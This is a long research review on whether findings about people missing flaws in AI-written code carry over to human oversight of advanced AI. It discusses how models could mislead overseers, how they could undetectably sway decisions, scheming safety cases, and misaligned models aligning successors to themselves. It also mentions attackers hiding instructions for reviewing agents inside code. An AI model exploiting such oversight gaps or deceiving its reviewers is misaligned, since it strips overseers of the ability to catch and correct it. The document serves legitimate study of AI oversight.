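Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. They watched 13 developers at work and surveyed 99 others, all with at least three years of professional experience. The developers they watched gave an agent a median of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two had plans of about 70 steps but never let the agent carry out more than six at once. Nine of the 13, all working in their own field, reviewed every change. Three others, on unfamiliar tasks, set the requirements and watched how the program behaved, but did not necessarily read the code.

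This is good evidence that experienced developers try to stay in control, and the session logs support it. Baumann and colleagues used an AI classifier to label users' replies to one agent, Claude Code, and estimated that users interrupted or pushed back on about half of all turns. Users did so at similar rates whether or not the agent wrote nearly all the code. But people can push back only on problems they notice, and Huang and colleagues did not check the finished code for defects that the developers had missed. One participant had migrated an application in three days and didn't think his team had caught a single bug since. The code may have been excellent, or it may have had bugs that nobody found. Working in small steps may not solve this, because people in the experiments still missed silent defects even though their tasks were small.

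### Safeguards around the individual reviewer

Most experiments end when the participant submits the code. In a working project, the code may then go through automated tests, a second reviewer and a trial release, and programmers can repair it if it fails. These checks may catch what the first reviewer misses, so experimental results can overstate the harm that one person's mistake would do.

Automated tests stop some bad code. In a hand-annotated sample cited by *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), failing builds or tests were among the main reasons agent-written pull requests were not merged. Thorough project tests may catch defects that the few checks supplied in an experiment would miss, but people still have to find any defects that pass those tests.

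A second developer does not always review the code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 21% of respondents relied on another developer to review agent-written code, although half required additional human review for high-risk changes. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes in five open-source projects and found that someone other than the author had approved 35% of the agent-written fixes and 53% of the human-written ones. In one of the projects, Airbyte, someone other than the author had approved only 17 of 162 human-written fixes, and developers merged their own fixes in 136 of the other 145 cases.

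A second reviewer also helps less than one would expect from the average failure rate. In the coding-agent experiment, participants failed to fix the refund error in 3 of 12 cases and the scheduling error in 11 of 12, an average of 58%. If a second person of the same ability checked independently, about 6% of the refund errors and 84% of the scheduling errors would get past both people, an average of 45%. Squaring the 58% average gives only 34%, because it ignores the fact that a defect that is hard for one reviewer is usually hard for the next.

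*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an unusually full set of safeguards. An operator with no formal software training used coding agents to build a platform that a healthcare practice relies on. Each change had to pass automated tests and a review by a separate agent. The operator then tried the change in a private staging copy and decided whether to release it.

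Staging worked well for pages and workflows that the operator could try herself. The clearest failures involved things she could check only through other software. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without raising an alarm, and another report left missing checks out of its pass rate. A monitor also misclassified legitimate long-running work as a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted operations. The operator learned to test the checks by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the relevant check failed.

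This case shows that a safeguard can have defects of its own that go unnoticed, though one case can't show whether the safeguards reduced the number of defects. Unnoticed defects also limit repair after failure, because nobody fixes an unusable backup until they discover the problem.

### Detection in real projects

The field studies support the laboratory findings on how people check code more than they support any of the laboratory numbers. In real projects, developers take passing tests as proof, and warnings increase after projects adopt agents. But none of these studies counts the flaws that reviewers saw and missed, so they give no figure to compare with the 39% repair rate from the coding-agent experiment. They also don't compare developers' confidence with the correctness of the code they approved, so overconfidence remains a laboratory finding. The field studies add that people now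 have more code than they can read closely, and that they approve an agent's actions as well as its code.

To measure detection in a real project, researchers could plant known defects in ordinary work or trace later failures back to the reviews that missed them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes versions of both for AI companies. In the first, a company directs an AI system to subvert its research and checks whether its everyday oversight detects this. In the second, it studies past defects and how much human and automated review each one received. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the first proposal, as described, mostly tests automated oversight, so a company would have to design the test around its people to learn what they would catch.

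## The view that the findings carry over and understate the problem

Some people who worry about overseeing advanced AI treat the coding results as close to a best case. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Code is unusually easy to check, because anyone can run it and see what it does.
2. People who oversee AI-written code still miss many of its flaws, and often feel sure that it is right.
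3. Advanced AI systems will do work that is harder to check, produce more of it, and make subtler mistakes.
4. People will therefore oversee advanced AI less well than study participants oversaw code.

Few people defend this whole view in one place. Researchers who study users provide evidence that people miss flaws. Others argue from theory that advanced systems will be harder to check, and most of their reasoning does not depend on coding studies.

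Both groups accept that code is easy to check. Dissanayake and colleagues chose programming for their experiment partly because they could judge the results objectively. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, class writing code for an experiment as a "crisp" task, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, as opposed to a "fuzzy" task without clear criteria. But some properties of code are much easier to check than others. In Perry and colleagues' signing task, testing whether the signatures were valid could not reveal the weak random numbers. Studies of security may therefore be further from a best case than the premise suggests.

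### Arguments from user studies

Dhanorkar and colleagues make a modest version of the inference. They interviewed experienced developers because they probably understand coding agents better than other professionals do. They reason that if even these developers struggle to oversee agents, people who understand agents less accurately probably struggle more. This inference is fairly safe because it changes only who oversees the agents, but it doesn't apply to specialists at an AI company, who may know more than the developers interviewed. Dhanorkar and colleagues also note that their participants gave agents small tasks, which made review easier, so longer tasks may well be harder to oversee.

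Wen and colleagues, who cite the study by Perry and colleagues as evidence of human weakness, found that training a model for human approval could make its wrong answers more convincing. They suggest that the same could happen with open-ended questions and ordinary software engineering, because the same human weaknesses are present there. They don't claim that any error rate will carry over, but they warn that future systems might become better at misleading people.

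Other researchers apply the coding results to AI agents in general. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites the 36-person coding-agent experiment to show the limits of human oversight when agents work through many steps. It also reports that 74% of the 86 deployed systems studied by Pan and colleagues relied mainly on human evaluation. If the coding results carry over, many deployed systems already depend on a weak safeguard.

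*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) comes closest to defending the whole argument. It starts from an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about the current situation, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each generation of AI has made this worse. Someone overseeing an older system had a single prediction to check, while a chatbot's user has to judge long answers that may have no single correct version. An agent's user has to follow plans, actions and intermediate results that arrive faster than anyone can review them.

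They also describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve work quickly, developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, and training then favors confident summaries that are easy to skim. Nobody has yet shown the whole loop operating. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence that AI use erodes skill comes from other activities, such as essay writing. One of its main sources on developers' shortcuts is the interview study by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi co-wrote, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent support.

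### Arguments from theory

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan to have AI agents do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The agents would help produce an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of how likely the next generation of agents is to not be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

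Researchers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to rely on substitutes such as honesty tests, judge what each result implies about real behavior, and combine the results. Suppose, for illustration, that ten papers each suggest a system is safe, and each has a one-in-five chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million if the papers are independent, but one in five if they all depend on one assumption that has a one-in-five chance of being false. People are bad at judging how much such evidence overlaps, and agents trained on people's judgments will tend to have the same weakness.

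Human researchers make these mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous ether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on the same correction, because an overly optimistic assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. They give five reasons why errors in AI-generated research will be harder to spot than errors in human research:

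- Training on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers tend to miss.
- Agents may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested.
- Copies of an agent share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training process, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
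- Agents can produce far more research than people can, which puts reviewers under pressure and makes hidden connections between results harder to find.
- A solution for systems far beyond human ability may depend on arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These reasons compare AI research with human research, whereas the argument from coding studies compares checking code with checking harder work. In several of the studies, an AI had written the code, so participants may already have faced some nonhuman mistakes and some effects of training for approval. Those two reasons predict worse oversight only if the problems grow. The volume of work, the need to combine many related results, and arguments beyond human understanding are clearer reasons to expect worse oversight, because most of the experiments involved short, separate programs. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of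 the errors current models make are still fairly easy to catch.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made a more general argument in 2025. When people can read a record of what a model did and judge it correctly, they have what researchers call ground truth. They can identify bad behavior, change the training, and check whether the change worked. Once a system is smarter than its overseers, its actions may be too complex for them to understand and its faults too subtle for them to notice. They can then no longer correct the system reliably or measure how often they make mistakes. Coding studies can report detection rates only because the researchers know the right answer.

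Hubinger did not think that developers had reached this point in 2025. He thought people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and that the main difficulty was how much there was to review. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, quotes his colleague Jan Leike as saying that alignment was still "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman.

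This is consistent with the user studies, even though people in them missed flaws in programs they could have understood, because Hubinger was describing what a careful reviewer could find and the studies measured what participants did find. A participant who missed the ignored refunds in the gym program could have found the error with one well-chosen test, but a reviewer who can't understand the work at all needs a different kind of help. The coding failures are therefore at least partly a different problem from the one Hubinger describes, and overseers of advanced AI could face both.

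### Oversight as an assumption in a safety case

AI companies sometimes rely on human oversight as a safeguard without measuring how well it works. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The case was for the claim that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. One step was that people under the company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do so.

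Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, objected that DeepMind had asserted that human oversight was strong without demonstrating it. DeepMind had promised "threat modelling and examples" in its diagram of the argument, but the reviewers found little more than a short comparison with the oversight of employees. They gave two counterexamples. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases, ordinary controls let a bad change through even though nobody was trying to hide it.

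The reviewers add that AI systems can work faster than employees, produce more than people can review, and repeat one fault across many copies. DeepMind had acknowledged several such differences. In its tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected.

Barrett and colleagues say they were trying to show only that the safety case doesn't justify its conclusion, not that severe harm will occur. They worked part-time for three months with little input from DeepMind, and they could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research. The coding studies strengthen their objection by providing evidence against the assumption that a reviewer will catch a bad change. But the claim that people will oversee advanced AI worse than they oversee code also needs to be demonstrated.

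### Does "bad here" imply "worse there"?

If people can't reliably catch a coding assistant's mistakes, we can be confident that they won't reliably catch a more advanced AI's mistakes either, as long as every difference between the two situations makes the task harder. We don't need to measure those differences to draw that conclusion. But if the people overseeing the advanced AI also have better tools and more training, we would need to know how much each change matters.

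The argument about oversight works the same way. It holds without measurements if every difference between the studies and advanced AI makes oversight worse or has no effect. If even one difference makes oversight better, the conclusion depends on the size of the effects. Suppose participants catch 40% of flaws, harder work halves this rate, and better conditions multiply it by two and a half. Overseers would then catch 50%, more than the participants did. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

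At least six differences might favor the overseers of advanced AI:

- They have more at stake. One participant in the coding-agent experiment said the tasks had felt low-stakes and that a serious task would have prompted more checking. Barrett and colleagues reply that companies also have economic reasons to weaken oversight, and that people scrutinize AI less as they come to trust it. This shows that incentives could push either way, but the argument needs them not to help.

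- They can be specialists. Holders of the view can point to the experienced developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who took shortcuts anyway. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that selecting and training better judges will be enough, because they consider human judgment fundamentally limited. Their reply is more convincing for work that no expert can follow than for work that an expert could check with enough time.

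- They can learn from experience. Participants fixed more defects after they had seen how their first solutions fared, although their average confidence hardly changed (4.17 out of 5 before and 4.09 after). Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who left an AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough, argues in the Transformer article that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a mistaken safety assessment may do its damage before anyone can learn from it. That reply doesn't cover smaller mistakes, which often do come to light.

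- They will have better tools. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise work they can't judge unaided, had worked better than expected. He also expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability. Bowkis and colleagues object that dividing a hard question into easier ones still leaves some difficult judgments, and that existing methods can't properly recombine uncertain answers that depend on one another. Mitchell and colleagues add that an AI's explanations can themselves be wrong and can increase misplaced trust.

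- They may get less false reassurance. Another participant ran the tests and, when they passed, assumed that the code was correct. No passing test can reassure someone who has to judge what an honesty experiment implies about a future model, so some of the misses in the studies may be peculiar to code. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason for doubt, citing research in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy.

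- The systems may make fewer mistakes, which could outweigh a lower detection rate. Holders of the view can answer that success makes people less careful. A regular AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described checking at first and then stopping once the system seemed to be doing a good job. They can also point to the harm that a single miss could do, but the argument's conclusion was about how well people oversee.

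People who hold this view answer more generally that these advantages may fade as the work gets harder. Time, care and expertise help reviewers who could understand the work much more than those who could not. The argument is therefore strongest for work beyond human understanding, where it rests almost entirely on theory and evidence about a gym's billing program adds little. The coding studies are more relevant to a nearer problem, in which people could understand each piece of work but have too much of it to check. Better incentives, specialist reviewers and better tools are most likely to help with that problem, so we can't assume that oversight will be worse there than it was in the studies.

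## The view that advanced oversight will differ too much for the findings to apply

Another response to the coding studies is that they were too unlike serious oversight for us to learn much from them. In the two best-known early experiments, most participants were students. Participants worked for a small payment on small programs, with models that developers have long since replaced. Nobody had trained them as reviewers, nothing bad would happen if they missed a flaw, and the only AI they could use to check the code was the one that had suggested it. A company deciding whether to release a powerful system could train reviewers, reward them for finding flaws, give them weeks to work, and have several AI systems search for problems first. On this view, the detection rates in the studies are a poor guide to the rate that company would achieve.

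This description doesn't fit some of the later experiments, which used professional developers and better models. But even those didn't test a trained review team or a separate AI reviewer, which could matter a great deal.

However, a difference between a study and its target may not change the result, so we need a reason to expect an effect from each difference. If the students missed a dangerous dose because the prescription didn't give the patient's weight, pharmacists reading the same prescription might miss it too. Likewise, higher pay wouldn't let reviewers find the weak random numbers in Perry and colleagues' signing task by testing whether the signatures were valid, though training might help by teaching them to ask where the random numbers came from. The argument can lead to the hopeful conclusion that oversight will be much better than the studies suggest, or to the skeptical one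 that the studies are no guide either way.

### Handing the checking to AI

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that coding agents can now serve every purpose of human code review, including finding defects, enforcing style and spreading knowledge of the code through a team. Developers at large organizations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review, and a proposed change often waits more than a day for useful comments. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review each change, with people stepping in only when the agent reports uncertainty or the change is especially risky.

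Monperrus calls having people approve code written by agents a dead end, because people approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, and they can't keep up with the volume. He doesn't expect them to do better under better conditions. He agrees with much of the pessimists' description of human reviewers, but thinks these weaknesses will matter less because people will no longer do most of the reviewing.

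The paper has no new data, and much of its evidence is about how well AI systems fix code rather than how well they review it. On SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the best systems went from solving under 2% to over 70% in about two years. A system solves a problem by producing a fix that passes the project's tests, but those tests may miss silent defects. Direct measurements of AI reviewers would be better evidence.

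AI reviewers also need someone to oversee them. Monperrus concedes that an agent may approve a flawed change without signalling doubt, and that the models that write and review code may share blind spots. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing agent inside the code, and nobody has a complete defense against this. His remedies include requiring several independent agents to agree and training them to signal uncertainty. Agreement helps only if the agents fail on different code. People would mainly see changes that an agent had flagged, so if an agent confidently approved a flawed routine change, usually no person would see it.

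The proposal also leaves people in charge of much of the oversight to which the findings would apply. Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and code for which a named person must be legally accountable. Deciding whether an AI system is safe to release is at least as risky as any of these. Even if agents took over all routine review, people would still have to make that decision, probably with AI reports as their main evidence.

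### Is it easier to evaluate work than to produce it?

Much of the hope for AI-assisted oversight rests on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, listed it among his reasons for optimism in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) and said it holds for alignment research too. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he explained how it might work with code. A person would struggle to find every bug in a large program written by a language model. But if a second model identifies a suspicious line and an input that makes it fail, the person only has to check that claim.

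Leike arranges tasks in levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks on their own. They can evaluate level-two tasks with help from an assistant trained only on level-one tasks, level-three tasks with help from one trained on tasks up to level two, and so on. Writing a large program might be a level-two task. It moves up a level if the test that proves the program has a bug is so complicated that a person needs help to check it. Leike acknowledges that it quickly becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might also be better than people at telling which level a task belongs to, and behave badly on the tasks they can't evaluate.

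The coding-agent experiment gives the principle some support. In 34 of its 43 misses, the participant never reached evidence that exposed the defect. For the gym program, an assistant could have supplied that evidence by suggesting a test with a refund. But in five other cases the participant had the evidence and didn't see what it meant. A real assistant would also miss some flaws and raise some false alarms. The assertion experiment is less encouraging, since participants had to judge only one line about a short function and still approved half of the wrong ones. But nobody gave them a failing input, which is the kind of help Leike has in mind.

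Two other alignment researchers, Paul Christiano and John Wentworth, have argued for years about how far the principle extends. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano wrote that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." Later that year, in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth gave a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth thinks the principle seems general because people tend to think of problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as guessing a password. He considers software security a practical exception because writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given program is secure.

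Christiano replied that an overseer doesn't have to accept every possible program. If it's unclear whether a program will stop, the overseer can reject it and ask for one that obviously does. He agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but said that it is usually easy to confirm a hole once someone has pointed it out, and that AI systems can point holes out. After looking at entries to a contest for innocent-looking C programs that secretly misbehave, he judged that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once they knew where to look.

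Another commenter objected that confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that no flaws remain. A single input on which a program misbehaves proves that it is flawed, but proving that it is sound requires ruling out misbehavior on every possible input. Even after an assistant had helped people find and fix ten flaws, they would still have to decide whether to believe it when it found no more. The principle therefore helps someone who is improving a system more than someone who has to decide whether the system is safe.

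An example in Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* has the same problem. Wei's example is that a team may spend years writing the code for a website like Instagram, while checking that the site works takes very little time. A quick visit can show whether the visible features work, but not whether the site stores passwords insecurely.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to their different views on how easy it is to verify work. He thinks most products in his home have flaws that buyers overlook because they don't know what to look for. He expects people who delegate alignment research to AI to overlook important flaws for the same reason. An example in the comments is a contractor who delivers a large piece of C code. The customer could check it with formal verification, which proves that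 code meets a precise specification, but writing the specification might take as much work as writing the code.

Critics of the post objected that Wentworth was attacking the claim that verification is easy, when Christiano had claimed only that it is easier than generation. A flawed refrigerator is consistent with Christiano's claim, since few buyers could build a better one. This is a fair defense of delegation, but checking also has to be easy enough for the overseer to do. If an analysis takes 100 hours to write and 20 hours to check properly, a reviewer with two hours to spare can't tell whether it is right, even though checking it is easier than writing it.

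The coding studies can't settle this dispute, because they didn't compare how well the same people write and check the same code. They also didn't test Leike's question of whether code is still easier to evaluate than to write if the evaluator can't run it.

### Supervising one step at a time

Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued that people might never have to supervise the most capable system directly. He was replying to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), in which Hubinger set out his worry about losing ground truth. If one generation of AI is aligned, Garriga-Alonso argued, it can help people align the next, which will be only slightly smarter and, for most of its training, less capable than its overseer. The new model then helps with its own successor. He compares this to mathematical induction, which involves proving a first case and then proving that each case leads to the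 next. He takes Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the first case. His evidence that each generation can help align the next is a sandwiching experiment, in which non-experts with AI help supervised a model on questions that experts could grade.

Hubinger agreed that this is the main hope and that it has a reasonable chance of working, but he doubted that the steps would stay small. He described progress as exponential, so the gap between successive models would keep growing. Another commenter replied that this depends on how progress is measured. The length of tasks models can complete has grown exponentially, while scores based on how often one model beats another have risen roughly in a straight line.

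Hubinger's other worry, which is harder to answer, is that a misaligned model that helps to design its successor could align that successor with itself instead of with people. One failed step could then spoil all the later ones. Unlike the steps of a mathematical induction, these handovers are not certain to succeed. If, for illustration, each had an independent 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time. People might improve the odds by repairing a failed step before the next one, but they would have to notice the failure first.

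The coding studies are still relevant to the start of this chain, because people have to decide whether to trust an AI system before they let it supervise anything. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic still relied extensively on direct human review to catch alignment problems, and Garriga-Alonso accepted that this should lower confidence in his own view. If reviewers miss flaws and are still confident in their judgment, the chain could start from a model that is less trustworthy than they think.

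### Can we learn anything from the studies?

The skeptic's conclusion doesn't depend on a forecast about AI helpers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about the effects of AI in general. It lists short artificial tasks, participants recruited for convenience, and rapidly changing AI systems as threats to external validity, all of which apply to many of the coding studies. The skeptic argues that we shouldn't use the studies to predict anything, since nobody has measured how far better conditions would offset harder work.

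This objection also weakens the hopeful conclusion, because much of the evidence for that conclusion comes from conditions unlike advanced oversight. For example, Leike reported that people found more flaws in summaries when they could read AI-written critiques. The model is now old, the task was very different from a safety assessment, and Leike called the effect fairly subtle. Anyone who dismisses the coding studies because of their tasks and models can't consistently rely on results like this one.

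The claim that the coding studies are completely uninformative is a strong one. A result is uninformative about a question only if it was equally likely whichever answer is true. Suppose we think it equally likely that overseers at AI companies would catch nearly all silent defects and that they would catch about half. If the 45% detection rate in the coding-agent experiment is twice as likely in the second case as in the first, the odds should move from even to two to one in favor of the second. The less the experiment resembles oversight at AI companies, the closer that factor of two should be to one, but it reaches one only if the participants' performance has no bearing on how the overseers would perform. This may be nearly true of participants who skipped checks because nothing was at stake. It is harder to believe of the security specialists in the experiment by Oh and colleagues, none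 of whom used a secure encryption key when they had an assistant.

A company that sets the coding studies aside would still have to answer Barrett and colleagues' objection by showing that its own reviewers catch dangerous flaws.

### Predictions that researchers could test

Researchers could test several of these claims now with an experiment Leike proposed in his talk. Researchers take real answers from an AI system, add a subtle flaw to some, and show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. Some evaluators get AI help and others don't. If AI help works as Leike hopes, the evaluators who have it should find clearly more of the flaws. However, an assistant might recognize that someone had altered an answer without understanding what was wrong with it.

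Monperrus expects agents to leave fewer and fewer defects for people to find. A software company could check this by having specialists closely examine a random sample of the changes its agents approved with confidence.

Garriga-Alonso listed findings that would count against his view, including that a model seems aligned but produces false safety research with no sign of this in its reasoning, and that the values of successive models drift apart. Researchers could also test a single step from a weaker model to a stronger one by planting faults in the stronger model and asking people and the weaker model to find them. Repeating the test with different pairs of models would show whether they find fewer faults as the gap between the models grows.

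The claim that the studies are uninformative can also be tested. In the coding-agent experiment, participants fixed the refund error far more often than the scheduling error. A company could plant both errors in ordinary work and see whether trained reviewers also caught the scheduling error less often. If so, the experiment would have been informative about trained reviewers, even if they caught far more of both errors than the participants did.

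Wentworth says his disagreement with Christiano is very testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work, with close investigation of many different things. Oversight is harder to study when no expert can judge the work. Sandwiching can't be used then, because it needs experts to grade the results. Planting flaws might work, since researchers can know that they made a piece of work worse even if they can't judge the whole of it. But they would learn only how well overseers catch the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

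## The view that causes carry over but rates do not

On this middle view, the coding studies show causes of failed oversight that may recur wherever people check AI work, but each percentage they report applies only to the tasks that produced it. Dissanayake and colleagues come close to this view. They say their overall results are specific to the defects they planted, but they treat the way participants went wrong as a general problem for people who oversee agents.

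Their results for the six tasks show why someone might separate causes from rates.

| Task | The agent's silent defect | Share fixed | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes | Also merged back-to-back classes | 8% | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Listed each member in only one class | 25% | 4.08 |
| Report each machine's status | Kept the first reading, not the latest | 33% | 4.00 |
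| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 45% | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 50% | 3.83 |
| Total each member's charges | Ignored refunds | 75% | 4.50 |

Programmers missed almost all the defects in the first task and caught most of them in the last, so a researcher who had used only the first would have reported a much lower detection rate than one who had used only the last. Both would have reported that programmers felt confident.

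The studies suggest at least three causes of missed flaws: people check less after an AI has succeeded, they run checks that could not reveal the flaw, and they feel confident without evidence that would justify it. The evidence is most detailed for the second cause. One participant in the coding-agent experiment copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle edge cases. Another had the agent write tests and then ran them. Neither had to work out which requirement the code might violate. A third participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tested this, and saw the code fail. The evidence that people check less after a success is weaker, because the sharp drop in repairs after one correct task came from only six people.

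### What an artificial experiment can show

*In Defense of External Invalidity*, by the psychologist Douglas Mook (1983), answers the complaint that laboratory experiments don't resemble real life. Mook argues that many of these experiments aren't meant to predict real life. A researcher may instead want to test what a theory predicts will happen in the laboratory, or to show what can occur, even if it rarely does.

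Mook added that a generalization may have more force because the setting was artificial. This is partly true of the coding-agent experiment. The programs were short, the requirements were written down, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Having too much code to read therefore can't explain why participants missed defects. But the stakes were also artificially low, which may have caused some of the misses.

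The middle view predicts that a failure will recur elsewhere, so proof that it can occur is not enough to support it. Laboratory findings have a mixed record of recurring in the field. Gregory Mitchell (2012) examined 217 comparisons between laboratory and field results from 82 meta-analyses. According to the summary in Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019), laboratory results predicted field results most reliably in industrial and organizational psychology, which studies people at work. Effects from social psychology laboratories were the most likely to reverse direction in the field. Large effects held up better than small or medium ones.

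Reviewing code is work, which is encouraging, but it also involves trust and confidence, which are topics in social psychology. A cause identified in the laboratory therefore needs supporting evidence from other settings. Interviews with experienced developers provide some, since several of them also treated passing tests as a guarantee.

### Evidence from older automation

Research on people who supervise machines predates coding agents by decades. Bainbridge warned about unprepared operators in 1983. Later researchers found that reliable automation makes people monitor it less, a pattern known as automation complacency. They also described automation bias, in which people defer to a machine's recommendation instead of looking for independent information. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed both in 2010.

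This research supports the claim that success makes people careless better than the coding studies, because it came from different machines and operators. It also gives a reason not to transfer the rates. Dissanayake and colleagues summarize it as showing that how much people rely on a machine depends on their trust, their workload and the machine's reliability. All of these are likely to differ between a student's programming session and a safety review.

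The older research is less helpful on checks that test the wrong thing. An operator watching a gauge usually knows what a bad reading looks like, but the participants who missed the refund error had to think of refunds before they could test for them.

### Tracing a cause from study to target

The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), using cases from biology and social science. He identified a problem he called the extrapolator's circle. Trott explains it in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book. To justify applying a result to a new setting, we need to know that the relevant causes work the same way there. But if we know the new setting that well, we may no longer need the original study. For example, a company that watched its reviewers closely enough to prove that they make mistakes in the same way as the study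 participants could count those mistakes directly.

Steel proposes comparing only some steps of the process. Aflatoxins, which are poisons made by mold, cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found the same effect in mice. They could not ethically dose people to learn whether humans respond more like rats or mice, so they compared how each species breaks the poison down. Mice detoxify it very effectively at a stage where rats and humans do not, which made the rat the better guide to humans. Steel recommends checking the steps where a difference is likely, especially late steps where any important earlier difference would show up.

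A company could do something similar with defects found after release, by searching its review records for any check that would have exposed them. If reviewers had mostly rerun existing tests, the cause found in the coding-agent experiment would probably be present at the company too. The company would have learned this from the study without knowing its own detection rate, which the sample couldn't establish because it would leave out the defects that reviewers caught and those that nobody found.

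Khosrowi (2019) points out in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that this works less well for situations that have not happened yet. The aflatoxin researchers already had data on people who had been exposed to the poison and developed cancer. Suppose instead that a program will hand out free bed nets against malaria in a place that has never had them. Existing data can't show whether people there will hang the nets over their beds or fish with them. Oversight of work that no expert can judge is similar.

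Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process, such as whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and asking people how they would use the nets. An AI company can already observe what its reviewers do after a test passes. Asking reviewers how well they would catch flaws seems less promising, because participants' confidence matched their results poorly.

Other philosophers give evidence about causes a smaller role. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, consider it highly questionable as support for extrapolation but potentially reliable as evidence against it. For example, if people missed mistakes because a test passed, those misses are a poor guide to mistakes in work that has no such test.

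Reiss (2018) argues in *Against external validity* that researchers should start with a hypothesis about the target, rather than with a study, and ask what evidence would establish it. The hypothesis might be that a company's reviewers approve safety analyses without checking the assumption on which the result depends. The coding studies would then be one source of evidence, alongside review records and tests with planted flaws. This approach seems better for a company that can study its own reviewers, but it doesn't help much with reviewers or systems that don't exist yet.

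### Adjusting for what differs

Rates can sometimes be transferred after an adjustment. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a treatment tested in Los Angeles that a researcher wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well in both cities for people of the same age, the researcher can take the result for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by that group's share of New York's population:

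P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over every age z

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means the researchers assigned the treatment rather than observing who chose it, and the star marks New York.

The same arithmetic applies to defects. If nine-tenths of the flaws in some target setting resemble the scheduling error, which 8% of participants fixed, and one-tenth resemble the refund error, which 75% fixed, the expected repair rate is about 15%. With the proportions reversed, it is about 68%. Both estimates assume that people in the target would fix each kind of error as often as the participants did. Khosrowi notes that re-weighting corrects only for a different mix. It fails if the same factor has a stronger or weaker effect in the target, or if the process there works differently.

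Even choosing what to adjust for requires knowledge of causes. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the researchers record language skill instead of age, and language skill has no effect on how well the treatment works. The Los Angeles result needs adjusting if New Yorkers' scores differ because they are older, but not if the scores differ only because New Yorkers learn the language younger. We can't tell which is true from the scores alone. Years of programming experience may pose the same problem. They might stand in for knowing where a certain kind of program goes wrong, but an overseer with twenty years' experience of other programs may not know that.

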